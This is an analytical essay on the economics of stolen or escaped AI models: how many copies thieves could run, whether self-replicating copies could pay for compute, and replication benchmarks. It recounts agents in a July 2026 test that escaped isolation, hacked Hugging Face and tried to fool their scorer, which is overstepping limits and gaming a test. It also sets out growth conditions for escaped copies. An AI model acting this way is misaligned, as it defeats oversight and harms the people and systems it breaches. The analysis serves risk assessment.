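Ord's argument applies best to a thief who wants a lot of work done, has limited compute, and has stolen a model that performs well only with long reasoning on each task. Suppose a thief has enough compute to run 10,000 agents, each finishing one task an hour. If every task needed 100 times as much compute, the thief could complete only 2,400 tasks a day instead of 240,000. That would make personalized fraud against millions of people impractical, but a spy agency interested in 50 organizations could still run 48 tasks a day on each.

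A government with large data centers may be able to pay for long reasoning at scale, so the extra cost limits criminals more than states. It offers little protection against anyone who needs only a few results, and less if the developer has trained the model to get the same results with shorter reasoning.

The limit lasts only until an open-weight model can do the same work with much less reasoning, because the thief can then switch to that model.

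## How many copies could a thief run?

The number of agents a thief can keep running is the hourly budget divided by the cost per agent-hour. Benchmarks give a rough cost for one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Thieves' budgets are unknown, so the budgets below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to scale up or down.

### What a million dollars buys

In the AA-AgentPerf benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, each H200 served 1.4 V4 Pro agents. If an H200 rents for $2.60 an hour, each agent costs about $1.86 an hour, or $16,300 a year, and $1 million would run about 61 agents for a year. If a GB300 rents for $8 an hour and serves 57.5 agents, each agent costs about 14 cents an hour, and $1 million would run about 820 agents for a year.

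Both rents are illustrative. Actual rents keep changing, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists cloud prices for each chip alongside its benchmark results. The table shows how many agents could run for a year on $1 million under different assumptions.

| Assumption | On H200s | On GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Rents of $2.60 and $8 an hour | 61 | 820 |
| Rents of $3 and $6 | 53 | 1,090 |
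| Rents twice as high as in the first row | 31 | 410 |
| Better tuning triples the H200's output | 184 | 820 |
| A leading closed model instead of V4 Pro | 1–6 | 14–75 |

The last row applies the ratio implied by Li and Bye's estimates, which is 11 to 57 V4 Pro agents for each agent based on a leading model. Even doubling rents changes the result much less than the choice of model or chip does.

Buying chips can be cheaper than renting them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) put the cost of owning an H200 at about $40,000. Spread over four years, that is $1.14 an hour. At that rate, $1 million a year would keep about 140 V4 Pro agents running.

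### An individual or a small group

Suppose an individual thief has $10,000. That would roughly cover a desktop computer that runs one slow V4 Pro agent. The thief could instead rent an eight-chip H200 server for $20.80 an hour and run 11 agents for 20 days. A full GB300 rack could run about 4,100 agents, but at $576 an hour the money would run out in 17 hours.

A small budget therefore limits the total work more than the number of copies running at once. If a job splits into thousands of separate pieces, 17 hours may be enough. But a cloud company would have to rent a whole rack to an unknown customer for less than a day, and the software would have to work almost immediately. A week of debugging on the rack would cost about $97,000. The thief could practice on an eight-chip server first, but the setup would still need changes to run well on 72 chips.

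A leading closed model may also be too large for the cheaper option. A model with 5 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would need three H200 servers, and the $10,000 would then last less than a week.

Most individuals could not afford to rent the hardware all year. At these prices, one H200 server costs about $182,000 a year and one GB300 rack about $5 million.

### A criminal organization

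With $10 million a year, a criminal organization could rent two GB300 racks full time. They would run about 8,200 V4 Pro agents, or 140 to 750 agents based on a leading closed model. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July through September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $10 million in just over two hours.

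An agent based on a leading model would cost about $1.50 to $8 an hour to run on a full rack. A thief whose fraud scheme earned more than that per agent-hour could use the profits to rent more chips.

A group that can't pass a cloud company's checks might buy chips on the gray market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and press investigations of chips smuggled into China, where reselling them is legal. One broker's order of 2,400 chips cost $120 million, or $50,000 each. Another vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

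$10 million would buy 200 chips at $50,000 each. If each chip could serve as many agents as an H200, they would run 280 V4 Pro agents, and the group would still need power and a building. Renting H200s for the same money would support about 615 agents for a year. Buying would become cheaper than renting only after about two years, and by then a better open-weight model would probably be free to download.

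### The most agents the world's chips could run

Li and Bye estimated how many agents the world could run if it devoted its new AI chips to them. Chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights and KV caches. They used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run.

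Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, puts the number of concurrent agents at about 30 to 170 million for the most capable models. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour employee, which accounts for Li and Bye's figure of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This comparison ignores the speed and quality of the work. The same chips could run 1.9 billion V4 Pro agents.

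If each chip ran 57.5 V4 Pro agents, that total would imply about 33 million GB300s, with as much 8-bit computing power as roughly 80 million H100s. In April 2025, Dean used a different method to forecast a world stock equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The two figures are close enough to make the hardware estimate plausible.

Far fewer agents will actually run, because companies also need chips for training and experiments, and data centers may not be ready in time. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That share would support 6 to 34 million agents based on the most capable models.

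Some older estimates assume the model runs on the chips used to train it. *Counting AGIs* quotes one that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing 10 words a second. A developer can use those chips once training ends, but a thief who copies the weights doesn't get them. On the assumptions above, the criminal organization with $10 million a year could run about one agent for every 200,000 that the world's new chips could support.

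### How much compute China has

A state can use chips it already owns or controls, so it is limited more by the national chip supply than by a yearly budget. Epoch AI measures this supply in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%, so China probably has the most compute of any potential thief.

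Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives China a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, because it leaves out smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, so the total would be roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

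Trade records support the idea that smuggling is substantial. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical for AI hardware. Stewart cautions that this doesn't prove smuggling, although the pattern fits established cases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

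Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips, 170 megawatts of power for its computers, and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its capital cost is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with the worldwide average of about $20,000 that Dean expected for 2026.

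### How many agents China could run

An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. If China's chips served agents as well as H200s do, Horinger could run about 113,000 V4 Pro agents, and a tenth of the country's compute could run about 280,000. The table compares these numbers with those for the other thieves.

| Thief | Hardware | V4 Pro agents | Agents based on a leading closed model |
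|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with $10,000 | One H200 server for 20 days | 11 | Model may not fit |
| Individual with $10,000 | One GB300 rack for 17 hours | 4,100 | 70–380 |
| Criminal organization with $10 million a year | Two GB300 racks | 8,200 | 140–750 |
| State | Horinger | 113,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| State | A tenth of China's compute at the end of 2025 | 280,000 | 5,000–25,000 |

The state figures could be too high or too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips have nearly three times as much memory as NVIDIA's for the same computing power, so counting H100-equivalents may understate how many agents they can hold. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, which would reduce the number. Any well-run GB300 racks would raise it a lot, since in the benchmark figures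 they serve about 16 times as many agents as H200s for the same arithmetic capacity.

Even at the low estimates, 5,000 to 25,000 agents running nonstop would work as many hours as about 20,000 to 100,000 full-time employees. That is more than enough to spy on thousands of organizations. The shortage of chips matters more if the state wants to compete with the American AI industry, which can run the same model on far more hardware.

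China's future capacity depends heavily on imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, they would add more compute than China could produce domestically until at least 2028. They would also exceed the country's entire stock at the end of 2025.

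The estimates for China leave out foreign data centers that Chinese customers rent, which US rules generally allow. Renting abroad would give a state more chips, but it would have to put the stolen weights on machines that another company controls.

### The stolen model in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional but detailed forecast of a theft by a state. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, China has 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its government is directing most new chips to one enormous site.

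In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-2, in February 2027. A version with an appendix on the theft gives the file size as about 2.5 TB for 5 trillion weights. That is 4 bits per weight, although the text calls the weights "half-precision", which usually means 16 bits. The attackers use an insider's credentials to copy 100 GB from each of 25 servers, and the whole operation takes less than two hours.

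DeepCent then has trouble running Agent-2 efficiently. The central site has 2 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power, but OpenBrain still has twice DeepCent's compute. DeepCent's chips are also weaker on average, come in several types, and are harder to connect. Its engineers use Agent-2 to work on these problems, and within about a month their hardware runs nearly as efficiently as the American companies' hardware.

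In March 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of the next model, Agent-3, at 30 times human thinking speed. DeepCent has half as much compute, so with the same share it could run about 100,000 copies of a model that size at the same speed. Even with its chip shortage, the thief would therefore have a very large workforce.

Dean's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, also shows how much the number of copies depends on how fast each one runs. A thousand hypothetical chips designed for inference could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The faster option would produce about 7% as many tokens in total.

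Some of the scenario's assumptions about China have held up well. It put China's compute at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million at the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues also expected smugglers to bring in chips equivalent to about 450,000 H100s in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 480,000.

The forecast of one giant site looks much less accurate. Horinger has about 4% of the compute that the scenario gives DeepCent's site in February 2027. This matters less for running agents than for training, because each group of chips can run its own copy of the model without a fast connection to the others.

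### Architecture, code and engineers

All these estimates assume that the thief can run the model about as well as an experienced company. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the architecture, and that someone able to steal them has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too. A reader of the post adds that the file format matters, because software objects that describe how the layers connect are much easier to use than a bare list of numbers.

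In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence steals code from OpenBrain for years before it steals the model weights, because code is easier to get and its theft is harder to detect. Russia also steals technical secrets but gets little use from them because it has no major AI project.

A thief who knows the architecture still has to get the model running correctly. Google released its open-weight model Gemma with a paper and an implementation, but the implementation was faulty, and getting the model to work properly took considerable effort. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang can handle much of the general work of serving, including batching. The thief's engineers would have to add support for any unusual parts of the stolen design, then check that the model's answers hadn't become subtly worse.

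Poor engineering can reduce the number of agents as much as a smaller budget can. A thief who gets a tenth of the benchmark output from a rack pays ten times as much for each agent-hour. Good engineers are worth more to larger operations. If a team of five cost $1.5 million a year, it would more than double the expenses of a group spending $1 million on compute, but add only 1.5% to those of a group spending $100 million.

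A small group could have an open-weight model write the missing code. Once the stolen model ran at all, it could help improve its own serving software, as Agent-2 does in the scenario. A lack of know-how would therefore probably hold up a competent thief only temporarily, but the delay matters when the stolen model's advantage over open-weight models may last only half a year.

### What would a thief use the model for?

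Selling access is probably a poor way to make money from a stolen model. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. An unreleased model might be worth more at first, since customers couldn't get it anywhere else, but the developer could then release it and undercut the thief.

A thief could also sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay over $100 million for them, but doubts that they would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a few months behind. The buyer would need enough chips to run the model.

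Criminals are more likely to want a model that will help with crimes its developer trained it to refuse. They need to compare a stolen model with the ones they can already download. In the Firefox test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, webpages written by GLM-5.3, which is free to download, could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers couldn't achieve the same with Chrome. A stolen model would be most useful against targets like Chrome, where the free model fails.

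For a state with its own AI industry, the largest benefit of a stolen model may be faster AI research. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, which is why China wants it before it is released. Banerjee also considers an unreleased model worth stealing mainly if it can speed up AI research. The thief would have to divide its chips between running the model and testing its ideas. Dean expects the leading company to spend 6% of its compute on running AI researchers in late 2027 and 35% on their experiments, so a state with few chips might run out of compute for experiments before it ran out of AI researchers.

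A state could also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with American models they can access as customers. Having the weights would remove the developer's usage limits and the risk of losing accounts, but the thief would have to pay to generate every token.

Dean guessed that OpenAI used about 5 trillion tokens from its largest model as training data in 2024. At 30 tokens a second, an agent writes about 950 million tokens a year. At that rate, writing 5 trillion tokens with a leading model on rented GB300s would cost roughly $70 million to $370 million. A state could afford that, and could reduce the cost by generating the text slowly in very large batches. A criminal organization would have to limit itself to a much smaller set of examples on a narrow subject.

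The thief might also publish the weights for ideological reasons. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this because of the diplomatic consequences, but an activist might. Once the weights were public, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model, so the world's spare chips, rather than the thief's budget, would limit the number of copies.

### What heavy use would reveal

Offering the model to the public would make the theft easy to prove. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious service. This works only if the developer can send messages to the stolen copy, which it couldn't do if a state kept the model inside its own research institutes.

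Getting the chips can attract attention too. *Diversion and resale* reports that the $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by NVIDIA. It also describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, which left some 50,000 unaccounted for. Checks like these can reveal missing hardware, but not who is using it or for what.

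Satellite images can show how much compute a state has at a large data center, but not whether the model running there is stolen. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images of its cooling towers, and used moving fans and parked cars as signs that buildings were in operation.

Smaller operations are much harder to detect. The benchmark figures imply that a GB300 rack draws about 68 kilowatts, roughly as much as 50 average American homes but very little for a commercial data center. The rack's owner would know who was renting it and that the chips were busy, but legitimate customers also keep their chips busy.

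## Could an escaped model pay for its own compute?

An escaped model has no owner to pay for its chips. It has to earn money to rent compute, run on other people's machines, or keep running on its developer's hardware without permission. Whether its copies multiply or die out depends on how much compute each copy obtains relative to what it uses.

### The break-even condition

Copies that rent their compute cover their costs if

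income per agent-hour > cost per agent-hour

Income here means what is left after other expenses, such as paying people to open accounts. If the agents spend everything they earn on more chips, the number of copies changes like this:

copies next period = copies now × (income per agent-hour ÷ cost per agent-hour)

A period is the time between doing the work and being able to spend the money, which the table sets at one month. The table starts with ten eight-chip H200 servers, which run about 110 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at a cost of $1.89 per agent-hour. The income figures are invented.

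| Income per agent-hour | Income ÷ cost | Servers after 6 months | Servers after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| $1.89 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| $2.27 | 1.2 | 30 | 89 |
| $3.78 | 2 | 640 | 41,000 |

Slow payment would limit the growth in copies almost as much as low pay. If clients took two months to pay rather than one, a ratio of 2 would multiply the copies 64-fold in a year instead of 4,096-fold.

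The formula describes only early growth. The 41,000 servers in the last row would hold about 328,000 chips, roughly a sixth of China's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Long before the agents had that many servers, they would run short of well-paid work, and chip suppliers would notice the demand.

### The first month's rent

The formula also assumes that the agents can add compute in small amounts, but a large model needs a whole server to run. A server with eight H200s, at $2.60 an hour per GPU, costs about $15,000 a month before the first copy earns anything.

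A smaller model can start with much less. The last two rows use rents from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) for two small open-weight Qwen models. The closed model is hypothetical, with 5 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each.

| Model | Smallest rental | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | Three H200 servers | $62.40 | $46,000 |
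| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One H200 server | $20.80 | $15,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $5–8 | $3,700–5,800 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1–2 | $700–1,500 |

The option with the lowest cost per agent-hour requires the most money up front. A full GB300 rack can run V4 Pro agents for about 14 cents an hour each, but renting the rack for a month costs about $420,000.

Having to rent whole servers also slows growth. If one server earns 10% more than its rent and the supplier rents only by the month, the agents need ten months to save the first month's rent on a second.

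Quantization lowers the starting cost. At 2 bits per weight, V4 Pro takes up about 0.4 TB and fits on four H200s, which would halve the rent if a supplier offered half a server. The compressed model would earn less, though. In Kim's tests, a 2-bit version of a much smaller model solved a quarter fewer long tasks than the original. If income fell by a quarter and cost by half, the ratio of income to cost would still rise by half. But a failed task can do more harm than the loss of its fee, especially if the mistake exposes the agent.

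### What the copies could sell

An escaped model that does honest work has to compete with AI companies, which have newer chips and enough customers to fill large batches. V4 Pro costs about 13 times as much per agent-hour on an H200 as on a full GB300 rack. A company with the rack could charge ten times its chip costs and still undercut an escaped copy on rented H200s.

The escaped model would also fall further behind each year. Roodman estimates that the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, while the cost of running fixed weights probably falls only 1.4- to 3.5-fold. If pay for honest work follows the price of ability, the ratio of income to cost falls about 4- to 9-fold a year. At that rate, a model that earned twice its costs when it escaped would drop below break-even in four to six months. The agents could switch to a newer open-weight model, but they would then be copying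 that model instead of the escaped one.

Income from crime doesn't have to follow the price of AI capabilities, because it depends on how much victims can lose. But human criminals would compete for the same victims, using open-weight models that are free to download. A single theft of one million dollars could pay to rent an H200 server for about five and a half years, but the number of copies would grow only if the agents kept bringing in money.

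### What RepliBench tested

*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests the separate skills a model would need to spread without human help. Its 20 task families cover obtaining the weights, getting money or compute, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running. The tests ran in closed environments, with outside services simulated where possible.

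The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time would score about 50% if its attempts were independent. A 7% success rate may be good enough for a task the model can repeat freely, but a cloud company might block an account after one failed identity check.

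*RepliBench* found that models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but all failed a simple identity check requiring a selfie and a matching ID. They also struggled to copy weights past realistic defenses and to set up agents that would keep running. The paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

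Those models are now old. UK AISI expected better image generators to raise scores on the identity check substantially. Air and colleagues cite a later UK AISI report, in which measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

RepliBench measures whether models can complete each step, so it gives no estimate of income per agent-hour. UK AISI also points out that success on every step wouldn't prove that a model could complete all the steps in sequence.

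### Why small models fit on more hijacked machines

A copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent, but it has to find and take over another machine before the owner removes it. The number of copies grows if

takeovers per copy per day × days before the owner removes it > 1

Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion. If each copy took over a suitable machine every 5 days and lasted 10 days, it would leave two successors. If it took over one every 20 days, it would leave half a successor on average, and the copies would die out.

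Few computers are suitable for a large model. V4 Pro would fit on an eight-chip H200 server but not on an ordinary office computer. Splitting one copy among many office computers would make it very slow, and if an owner switched one off, the copy would stop until the agents replaced the missing piece.

Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single A100. At 4 bits per weight it would take up about 14 GB, which fits on many gaming cards. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying 14 GB takes about two minutes, while copying V4 Pro's 0.8 TB takes almost two hours.

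Small models therefore have many more possible hosts, but each copy can do less. A gaming computer is also an unreliable host, since its owner may switch it off at night or notice that games have slowed down. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have GPUs suitable for even the small models in their tests. They think the main obstacle to real-world replication is probably finding such servers that an agent can reach and break into.

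### Palisade's replication tests

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model's weights and agent software onto it, and start a copy that answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments.

| Agent | Weights it copied | Chips for the copy | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
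|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | One A100 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | Two H100s | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | One A100 | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 33% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so both installed Qwen's instead. Their results show how well a strong model can set up a weaker one on a machine it has broken into. To spread its own weights, a leading closed model would first have to get them out of its developer's systems, then find much larger machines to run them.

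Breaking into the server was often easier than making a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Strong models quickly got better at the whole process. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. A chain of copies is therefore possible under easy conditions. The researchers had equipped all four machines with suitable chips and had directed each copy to its next target. The targets had none of the usual defenses and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep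 them.

### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also built a simulator that uses the measured copying times and success rates to project how a population of copies would grow, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in one simulation.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose each copy attacks one new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time. The population then grows 1.81-fold each round and reaches about 13,000 after 16 rounds, or 12 hours.

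But in the experiment, Opus made copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time. At that rate, 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies. At 6%, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the third step of a chain, they would produce two or three.

The number of machines is just as unrealistic. At two H100s per copy, 13,000 copies would need 26,000 H100s, all poorly defended and reachable over the internet. The researchers describe the result as an upper limit. Real agents would have to search for targets, and many attempts would fail or attract attention.

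### The developer's own chips

A model that keeps running on its developer's hardware doesn't have to pay rent or copy its weights elsewhere. It can also use far more compute than it could easily rent. A thousandth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would equal about 1,700 H100s. At H200 rents and serving rates, that much compute would cost about $3.2 million a month to rent and would run about 2,300 V4 Pro agents, or 40 to 210 agents based on a leading closed model.

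An incident in July 2026 shows how agents can use a developer's compute for their own ends. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the AI repository Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They weren't trying to earn money or set up copies elsewhere.

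The primary reports don't describe the agents moving any model weights. OpenAI's technical report lists credentials, private data and four private code repositories among what the agents took from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also lists internal datasets and credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The agents went well beyond their existing access. They used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. On July 19, agents also gained administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI later locked down the weights of the internal model's family on its own systems as a precaution, which isn't evidence that agents had copied them.

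OpenAI paid for the agents' reasoning throughout, because they were running as part of its tests. Running 700 agents based on a leading model at once on full GB300 racks would cost roughly $1,000 to $5,600 an hour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the message board let agents pool work and compute from separate test runs, so they could put far more compute into a shared project than any one of them had.

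The agents also depended on those runs continuing. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. The agents' failure to find the information they wanted about the scorer also contributed to the drop.

OpenAI was slow to notice the problem but acted quickly once it did. Agents regained internet access on July 8, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on July 19. The company began stopping the tests soon afterward and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family. On July 29, it found and shut down another version, which was lightly used. A small group of agents might therefore go unnoticed for longer than a large one, even on hardware the developer controls.

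| Source of compute | What the model pays | What it needs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | About $1.89 per V4 Pro agent-hour on H200s | Income, accounts and a first payment | Cloud companies and payment services |
| Hijacked | No rent, but time spent breaking in | Poorly defended machines with enough memory | Each machine's owner |
| The developer's | Nothing | A way to start or redirect jobs unnoticed | The developer |

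### Would the copies multiply or die out?

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks we are rapidly approaching a point where a rogue AI could copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could shut it down. Air and colleagues note that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, while organizations typically take days to find an intruder.

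Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly counters that test environments like Palisade's are often "like soft jelly", and that even moderate monitoring could make the results much less alarming. Other experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* are more worried about criminals using such agents. A human backer could pay the first month's rent, pass an identity check and restart failed servers, which would spare the model several of the hardest steps.

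For rented compute, shutdowns can go into the growth formula:

copies next period = copies now × share that survives × (income ÷ cost)

If the agents earn 1.2 times their costs, defenders can shrink the population by closing more than 17% of its accounts each month, provided the agents also lose the money in them. If the agents earn twice their costs, defenders have to close more than half. Reducing the agents' income or raising their costs makes every shutdown more effective.

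Those who doubt that an escaped model could pay for its own compute argue that companies have far more chips and keep releasing better models, so it would struggle to find legal work that covered its costs. They add that crime might pay better, but a larger criminal operation leaves more victims and more payments to trace.

The counterargument is that agents could split into many small groups with separate accounts and methods, so that finding one would not expose the rest. They could pay people to rent or buy chips for them, and look for countries with weak controls. Police have struggled to eliminate human hacking groups completely, and equally skilled agents might be just as hard to eliminate.

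Both sides could be right, because a population can be too small to compete with AI companies and still be hard to eliminate. The danger from the remaining copies then depends partly on whether they earn more than they cost to run. If defenders shut down 99% of the copies, the population would recover in about seven months if the rest earned twice their costs, but would keep shrinking without further action by defenders if the rest earned only 90% of their costs.

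## Which harms need many copies, and which need only one?

Inference cost limits how many agents a thief or an escaped model can keep running, so it matters most for harms that grow with the number of agents. A single copy could answer a criminal's questions about a laboratory procedure, but it couldn't hold scam conversations with a million people in a month.

### Flat, proportional and threshold harms

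Let *n* be the number of agents someone can afford. Harm can depend on *n* in several ways:

flat: harm = *h* if *n* is at least 1, otherwise 0

proportional: harm = *h* × *n*

threshold: harm = *h* if *n* is at least some minimum *m*, otherwise 0

The table uses *h* = 1 and *m* = 1,000. The units of harm are arbitrary and differ between columns, so only changes down a column are meaningful.

| Agents someone can afford | Flat | Proportional | Threshold |
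|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

If running costs fall tenfold, a thief can run ten times as many agents on the same budget, which is one row down in the table. A flat harm stays the same, and a proportional harm becomes ten times larger. A threshold harm becomes possible for a thief who goes from 100 agents to 1,000, but a thief who goes from 10 to 100 still has too few.

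Real harms only roughly follow these functions. For example, fraud stops growing when the criminals run out of victims, and an organization with slightly fewer agents than it needs may still do some damage.

### The bill for advice on a biological weapon

Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs correct information, materials and laboratory skill. If one copy of a model can supply the information, a hundred more copies giving the same answers add very little to the harm, so the relevant cost is that of running one copy for the length of the project.

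Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions a day for 180 days. For each question, the model reads 20,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning. These figures are invented and deliberately high. They total 360 million input tokens and 36 million output tokens, which would cost about $4,300 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, before any discount for cached text. A tenfold fall in price would save less than $4,000.

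A thief would pay more, because one user can't use a large machine's full capacity. A stolen model with 5 trillion weights needs three H200 servers, which rent for about $62 an hour at the prices used earlier. Writing 36 million tokens at 28 tokens a second would take about 360 hours, or two hours a day for six months, and cost about $22,500. That would stop some individuals but hardly any organizations. A Mac Studio running DeepSeek V4 Pro could write the same amount in about 43 days and read the input in another 30, even without caching.

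It is much less certain how much the advice would help a novice. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. That is weaker evidence than a measurement of how much the models help. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools, for literature review, writing, coding and other tasks. But these biologists are trained researchers, who can recognize a bad answer.

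Practical laboratory work is still difficult for models. In *Import AI 475* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a partly automated laboratory. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3% of them at about $41 per task. The tasks are ordinary chemistry, biology and materials science, so the result is weak evidence about weapons work. But it suggests that someone attempting such work would run into failed experiments long before running out of money for tokens.

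### What an AI cyberattack costs

Breaking into many separate networks is closer to a proportional harm, because each network takes separate work. UK AISI has measured the cost of breaking into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in.

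The table combines the costs and times in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) with those from Epoch AI's browser tests, reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

| Target | Model | Successes | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | $168 (median) | 15.4 hours (median) |
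| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 (median) | 42.6 hours (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Firefox | GLM-5.3 | 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 each | 12 hours at the fastest, 48 allowed |
| Chrome | GLM-5.3 | None | About $100,000 in total | – |

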